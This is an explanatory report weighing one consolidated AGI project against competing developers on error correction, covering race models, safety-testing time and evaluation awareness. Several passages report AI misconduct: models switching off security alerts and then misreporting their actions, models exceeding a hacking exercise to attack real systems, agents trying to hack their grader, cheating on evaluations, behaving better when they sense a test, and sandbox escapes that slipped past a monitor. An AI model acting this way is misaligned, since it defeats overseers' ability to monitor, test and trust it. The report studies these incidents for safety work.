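# Would a single AGI project correct its errors better than several competing ones?

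## What would consolidation mean, and which errors would it have to correct?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are competing to build it. Some researchers and policymakers would prefer consolidation, which means bringing the leading developers' models, staff and computing power into a single project under one decision-maker. Their reasons include national security, cost and the belief that one project would notice and correct its errors more reliably than rivals hurrying to stay ahead of one another.

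The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) lists them: an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main laboratories or a single consortium for their research, and one company winning and depriving the others of chips. Altman favoured the inspectorate and called one company's victory "terrible".

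### How developers make and check a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. Its development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network running on thousands of specialised chips learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous dataset. This produces the weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers then train the model further by showing it good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can operate a computer. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens during this later training.

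Meanwhile, staff and some outside testers evaluate the model, checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, compared how often the companies' own rules then required such tests, measured by growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI required tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

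Developers usually use a new model internally, to write code and help with AI research, before releasing it to customers. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can withdraw it later, which is impossible once the weights are published.

However, harm can occur before release. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thief could steal the weights of a model in internal use, employees could misuse it, and a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of the company's hardware before its training had finished. A check just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

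In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies also train large models.

### Forms of consolidation

The fullest discussion of the question so far is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. A footnote in the paper's forum version defines centralising as either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. The difference matters for error correction because a merged project would inherit its former rivals' experts, models and incident records, whereas a sole survivor might inherit none of them.

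In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to replace him and discussed merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, according to a Reuters report described in 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In the merger that Altman described in 2026, one body would decide when to release a model, which countries should get it and when to stop.

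The best-known proposal for a US national project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating", a defence-procurement label that would give the project's supplies national priority. But neither measure would merge these companies, and several contractors could take the money and continue competing.

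A government that wanted a merger might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the government's project, because the project would hold the necessary computing power, though she notes that this reading is contested. She takes no position on whether centralising is wise. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. That argument is separate from the question of whether a single project would correct its mistakes better.

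The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. She cites Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Politicians who use the phrase seem mostly to mean speed and national effort. The argument that a single project would correct its errors better depends instead on that project having unified control and little pressure to hurry. A programme "dedicated to racing" would still be under that pressure.

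Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies likewise make individual decisions that could harm millions of people. Consolidation would leave one person making those decisions unless the project's rules divided the authority.

The US government's flagship AI program, the Genesis Mission, is looser than any of these arrangements and does not put the AGI developers under one decision-maker. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission, which began in November 2025, as a partnership of 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to science. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, put its size at more than $5 billion and 278 projects.

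Proposals for an international project go back about a decade, to when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The most detailed design, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

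The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions but not for major ones, which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty counts deploying a model as a major decision. It does not list starting a training run as one, although a scaling policy agreed by supermajority would govern development as a whole. The author wants the monopoly chiefly for the "breathing space" it would give to slow down or pause, but worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions, and has grown more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing the note.

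Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower body that would do only pretraining and safety testing. Private companies would get access to near-frontier models, adapt them and sell the results.

An inspectorate fits none of these forms, because the developers it inspects remain separate. Neither does the standards body described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which the three companies hope to launch by early 2027. But in the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a commenter argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which model, and how, amount to centralisation. A co-author replied that the word should mean a single project doing the pretraining, because the distinctive dangers come from sole control of the technology. The narrower meaning is also more useful here, because a regulator can refuse permission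 but does not pool developers' staff or data.

### What counts as correcting an error

Error correction means noticing a mistake, establishing its cause, fixing it and stopping it from recurring, before it does irreversible harm. An organisation can manage some of these steps and fail at others. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, summarised in 虎嗅's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), show this. While helping to repair systems, the models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring connections, then gave accounts that did not match what they had done. OpenAI noticed, but as of October 21 nobody had a satisfactory explanation. Engineers can turn alerts back on without knowing why a model turned them off, but they cannot be confident that it won't happen again.

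One kind of error is a flaw in a model. Developers find such flaws through tests and through incidents in use, and they usually respond by retraining the model, restricting what it may do, or withdrawing it. More incidents and more investigators should make a flaw easier to diagnose, so pooling them across projects looks attractive.

A flaw in a safety method is harder to catch. Suppose a developer relies on a test that a model can pass while keeping the defect the test should detect. The developer is then reassured by good results, and the same defect can go unnoticed in every later model that takes the test. This is a realistic concern because safety methods are still new. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that companies had often defined their danger thresholds loosely, and that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would move a model into its next safety level. She recommends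 that a government project give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. A merged project might use a second method to find failures in the first, or it might settle on one method and drop the rest.

Even when the tests work, the people in charge sometimes make a wrong decision to train or release a model. They may never hear of the results, or they may go ahead anyway under commercial or political pressure. Better science does not prevent this. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that technical teams learn of a danger first, so she asks for reporting duties, a protected channel for dissent and a board with the legal power to refuse. Consolidation would remove some of the pressure to go ahead, but also the chance that a rival's leadership, looking at similar evidence, decides differently.

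### Why irreversible errors change the comparison

In an ordinary market, no particular firm has to be good at correcting its own mistakes. A firm that sells bad products loses customers and closes, better firms take its place, and the survivors learn from what went wrong. This works as long as the damage is limited and other people can still respond. Even a fatal air crash leaves wreckage for investigators to study and an industry able to change. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, as saying, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

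If developers lost control of a system more capable than they are, no one might be able to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that developers may therefore be unable to proceed by trial and error, and must judge in advance whether they are on course to align such a system. If she is right, replacing failed firms would not prevent the worst mistakes, and avoiding them would depend on how well developers catch them beforehand.

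The commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued for one project by comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, where a single bad draw could be catastrophic. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *p* of an irreversible failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five projects and a hypothetical risk of 5 percent each, that probability is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project.

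Merging may reduce the risk by less than calculated above. If the five projects use the same methods and would fail in the same circumstances, their joint risk falls back towards 5 percent and merging gains little. A single project that trains five models in succession may also run the risk five times. And a merged project could be worse than its predecessors at catching errors, which would raise its *p*.

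One of the essay's authors replied differently, suggesting that perhaps "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible laboratory might find a workable alignment method, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make everyone else change course. If five independent attempts each had a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 92 percent. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable knowledge with competitors. The disagreement is about whether the most careless project or the most careful one determines the outcome. The author thought the careful one mattered more at the capability levels then and for the next few years, but accepted that this could reverse once AI became superhuman. By that reasoning, the case for a single project gets stronger as models improve.

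### The case for one project, and the main objection

Supporters can point to five advantages:

- A sole developer has no rival to beat, so it has less reason to race, which means cutting safety effort or time in order to stay ahead.
- It can wait for checks that take months.
- It can put specialists who now work for competing companies onto the same problem.
- It can examine every model, training record and incident report, and may see a pattern that no single company's data would show.
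- It can stop without handing the lead to a competitor.

All five are weaker if a serious developer remains outside, and Davidson and Hadshar's single project would still face China.

The main objection is that one project would create a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same methods, models and assumptions, so one flaw affects everyone. Davidson and Hadshar add that fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. They tentatively oppose centralising, mainly because of the concentration of political power, which affects error correction only where it lets the people in charge hide bad news.

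Competition does not guarantee variety either, since separate companies can produce much the same fault. 龙 recounts in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into or damaged computer systems belonging to other companies or to their own developers.

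## Does competition make developers skimp on safety, and would one project end it?

A company that spends another six months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk can fall behind firms that put speed first, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run. How much this pressure reduces safety depends on how many rivals there are, how badly each wants to beat the others, and what they know about one another. Researchers have used game theory to study all three.

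### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

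A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 wins about 59.5 percent of the time, which raises its expected value to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until they reach *s* = 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's expected value from 0.25 to about 0.24.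 Each team is then as likely to win as it was at the start, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

More generally, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, settle at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

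Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

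Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leading team in the model chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

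Adding teams nearly always increases the risk. It can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a weak team that skimps on safety rarely beats that many rivals. Since such cases are unusual, the paper recommends encouraging groups to merge.

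In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. This result assumes that a team can be as safe as it chooses to be, an assumption that favours mergers. The model therefore applies to wrong decisions to go ahead, but not to undetected flaws in AI models or tests, which could remain after the race had ended.

### Where later models differ

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by giving up safety, so both states keep more of it. Openness also becomes safer than secrecy, because states that can see each other's capabilities often find they are far apart and compete less. The earlier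 warning about public information holds only in highly decisive races. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might settle the outcome, which would make the AI race highly decisive and therefore more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's carelessness can cause one too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. This case fits an industry in which several companies deploy powerful models at once.

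A team's position in the race also affects whether it cuts corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when a state deploys a technology before learning how to limit its risks. A lagging state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it has caught up. A very hostile one that is not far behind cuts corners, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because states that were holding back may then start using it.

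An experiment with human players supports the claim about laggards. In each round, a player's company takes either a safe step forward, at a cost, or an unsafe step that is 50% longer and raises the chance of a setback. Neither player knows when the race will end (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to take the unsafe step, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. However, the setback could hit only the player in front, so participants were risking their own prospects and not everyone's safety.

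In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the cases they consider.

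Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It bears only part of the danger that its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two companies and 81 percent with four or five.

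The 75 percent is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute figures. If the companies stay separate but a common rule sets each one's research effort at the level that is best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe drops to 6 percent and the period lasts 69 months. This rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. If only one company restrains itself that much, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls only to 57 percent. The important factor in this model is a single speed limit that binds every company, which either a merger or an enforceable law would achieve.

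Companies might hold back even without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The further the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader has reason to pause until the threshold catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

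*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that a shared catastrophe does not deter racers, however large it is. The catastrophe strikes the leader and the follower alike, so it does not affect their choice between moving first and moving second. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about what a firm gains by waiting. For them, a pause can lower the danger because the rival has its own reasons to pause too. A pause protects nobody if the rival would continue anyway.

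### Signs of the race in actual rules

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks and guards against dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

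The clause follows the logic of the 2013 model. Losing to a careless rival is worse than losing to a careful one, because the careless rival is more likely to cause a disaster. So when one team lowers its safety, the others have more to gain from winning and more reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's conditions limit this, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. A clause that permits reduced safeguards is weaker evidence than a case of a company reducing them under pressure, but it shows that a leading developer, when writing its safety rules, expected to take a less careful competitor's behaviour into account.

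Governments respond to rivals too. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, recount that President Trump, soon after taking office, rescinded an order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. Six months later the White House published an action plan, "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson think racing China is not worthwhile. But the government changed the rules, and it would still have a rival in China if American companies merged.

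### Can rivals pull each other up?

Dario Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and market-like forces push others to adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Forethought adds that competitors have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look responsible.

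Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and his evidence is mostly his experience of hiring. One recent development does fit his account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six AI and chip companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which advocated similar steps across the industry. It is hard to know how much of this was imitation, since all the signatories faced the same public concern and the same president.

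The accord is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed, so safer companies may go faster. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies also put more into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same increase and a common speed rule, it falls to 4 percent. A race to the top also works best on practices that outsiders can see, because recruits and customers cannot reward a company for careful internal decisions they never hear about.

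Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, although leading also speeds up the field. He now wants legislation to control the pace. But if the developers merged, staff who disliked the sole developer's safety practices could not leave for a more careful competitor, and critics could not point to a better-run company.

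### Which races would a national project end?

A merger of the American companies would end the commercial race among them. No domestic competitor could profit if the merged company delayed a release, and developers would no longer have to guess what their domestic rivals were hiding. This would reduce the errors that come from hurrying to market, a benefit that the models also predict in most cases.

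Some rivalry would continue inside the project. Forethought mentions racing between teams but doesn't say how strong it would be. Teams might compete for computing power or for credit for a breakthrough, but they would also share in each other's success, so they should mind losing to each other less than separate companies would. A director could also overrule a team that cut corners, whereas no company can give orders to another. Racing inside the project therefore looks like a smaller problem than racing between companies, unless the director also wants to rush.

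Davidson and Hadshar's second reply is that regulation could temper the race between separate companies, for instance by requiring a central body to approve the training of significantly more capable models. They consider this "pretty feasible", though they admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field and that they could be wrong about this. Gan's common rule supports their view of what regulation could achieve, if a government would enforce it. But Forethought notes that good regulation of separate companies and a good national project probably go together, since both depend on the US government doing its job well. A government that relaxes safety rules to beat China would probably do the same in its own project.

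China is the harder problem for supporters of a merger. They can argue that pooling American computing power would lengthen the country's lead and give it more time to slow down later. Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. China might respond by centralising its own development and trying harder to steal the model's weights, or it might blockade Taiwan to obstruct the American project. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might cancel out the gains from pooling. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably intensify the race between the two countries, but they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to keep up.

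*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports their worry, arguing that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A longer lead would not necessarily reduce risk-taking. By the reasoning in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it helps if China falls so far behind that taking risks is pointless, but a hostile and capable China slightly further behind than today might take more risks. Officials on the leading side might also take more risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

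In the 2013 model, if nobody knows anyone's capability, replacing five American companies and one Chinese developer with two national projects lowers the risk unless enmity more than triples. Enmity could rise that much, because an American company may not mind much if another American company succeeds, while each government may see the other's success as a disaster. This calculation is crude, since the model gives all teams the same enmity.

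The Manhattan Project hurried even though it had no domestic competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller, one of its physicists, feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some members remained worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's emphasis on speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the war against Japan was still going on and the project continued.

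A foreign competitor also limits how long a single project can wait. In one of Gan's calculations, the companies follow the best common rule that delays them by no more than 12 months. A merged project with a rival one year behind would be in roughly the same position. The chance of catastrophe under this rule is 47 percent, compared with 75 percent in the unrestrained race and 6 percent when the companies can take as long as they like.

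## Which safety checks need more time than rival developers allow?

A twelve-month delay lowers the risk only if it lets testers find something they would have missed in a few weeks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's checks into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. More computers can speed up a fixed test, but they help less when the behaviour takes a long time to appear or when each step of an investigation depends on the last.

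### Why some checks are slow

An agent that works on a task for a week takes a week to test, and it may go wrong only on the last day. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that short tests are also poor at revealing problems that involve swarms of agents or a model's memory.

Testers have to repeat these trials because agents do not behave the same way every time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, testers who did a single run would miss the fault about four times in five, while those who did ten would have a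 90 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they would need about 30,000 runs. Testers can do these runs side by side, so finding a rare fault in a short task takes more computing power but not much more time.

Explaining the fault took longer than finding it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise in simulation and asked the model what the exercise allowed. AISI published their findings on October 23, about three months after the incident. Anthropic had already moved on to a newer model by November 12, when *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticised the safety report on Mythos 5.2.

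Auditing a model's training means searching the data, tasks and rewards that shaped it, along with enormous records of what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, including some from training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan and found nothing else as serious.

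That wider search was finished by September 9, about six weeks or less after the first disclosure. The reading was fairly quick, but the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. A project with no competitors could make the same mistake.

Researchers also study a model's internal workings. They record its network's activity during a task, look for a pattern that accompanies some idea, such as "this is a test", and strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the model acts differently. A pattern may mean something else in another setting, so they have to check it in many settings. They must repeat much of this work for each new model, because its weights are different.

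Repeating a training run can show where a flaw came from. If developers train a new model the same way and the flaw returns, their method probably causes it. If the flaw disappears when they leave out some of the data, that data may be the cause. But a frontier training run can last for months and uses chips that could train the next model, so a company in a race has good reason not to repeat one. Retraining a smaller model takes less time and computing power, though Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A merged project would have more time, and it could use its pooled chips to repeat the full run while training the next model.

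Finally, a developer can introduce a model to its own staff in stages, starting with a few users and limited permissions. Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear and for someone to notice them. annawang suggests at least 10 days of testing before any internal use, perhaps rising to 90. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, but only before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026) considers the wait far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

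### How much time testers get

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models.

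The Financial Times based its report of shorter safety testing at OpenAI on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. Shorter testing need not be worse, since developers can automate work that people once did by hand, but the Financial Times also reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The report probably exaggerates the usual cut in testing time, because it compares one long test period with the shortest recent ones.

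Outside testers have also often started late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently they often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In that incident, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

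Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in saying this. But UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have not kept up.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to give outsiders longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Evaluators already working inside a company can start before a model is finished. Amodei gives them the job of verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess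 alignment, so the company still decides when to release the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need to know whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

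A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic tries to determine whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice by examining the model's internal activity and having another model judge. cheema reports that it did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

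A small experiment suggests that a model can look safer than it is when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting shortcut, then adding a line to the prompt that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice tried this in only one environment and calls the result tentative.

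Safety tests can also make models look worse than they do in real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real work, where they met warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test supposedly measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives moving them in opposite directions.

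The two findings may be compatible. peralice's extra line told the model that it was being tested, but also hinted that the test was about behaviour. If the hint caused most of the effect, hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding that it is a test. Either way, testers cannot correct a score by assuming that models always behave better when someone is watching.

They also cannot dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real. In the simulated versions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

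Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning, but capable models need to write less of it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the models AISI had tested. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The model was also a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

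UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to consider how audits, monitoring and incident investigations could all become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the decline since then has been faster than AISI anticipated.

Cheating makes even a simple measurement of ability harder to interpret, so testers now have to spend part of their time working out what a result means. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

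### What would developers do with more time?

Amodei argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight. He also thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

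The incidents of 2026 support the second half of this argument. Researchers can now test whether a model that attacked real people does so again under different circumstances. The first half is less convincing, because some of the necessary work did not require a dangerous model. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most testing about two months after reporting the incident. Engineers could have built much of this in 2023, although they would have had to guess which failures to prepare for.

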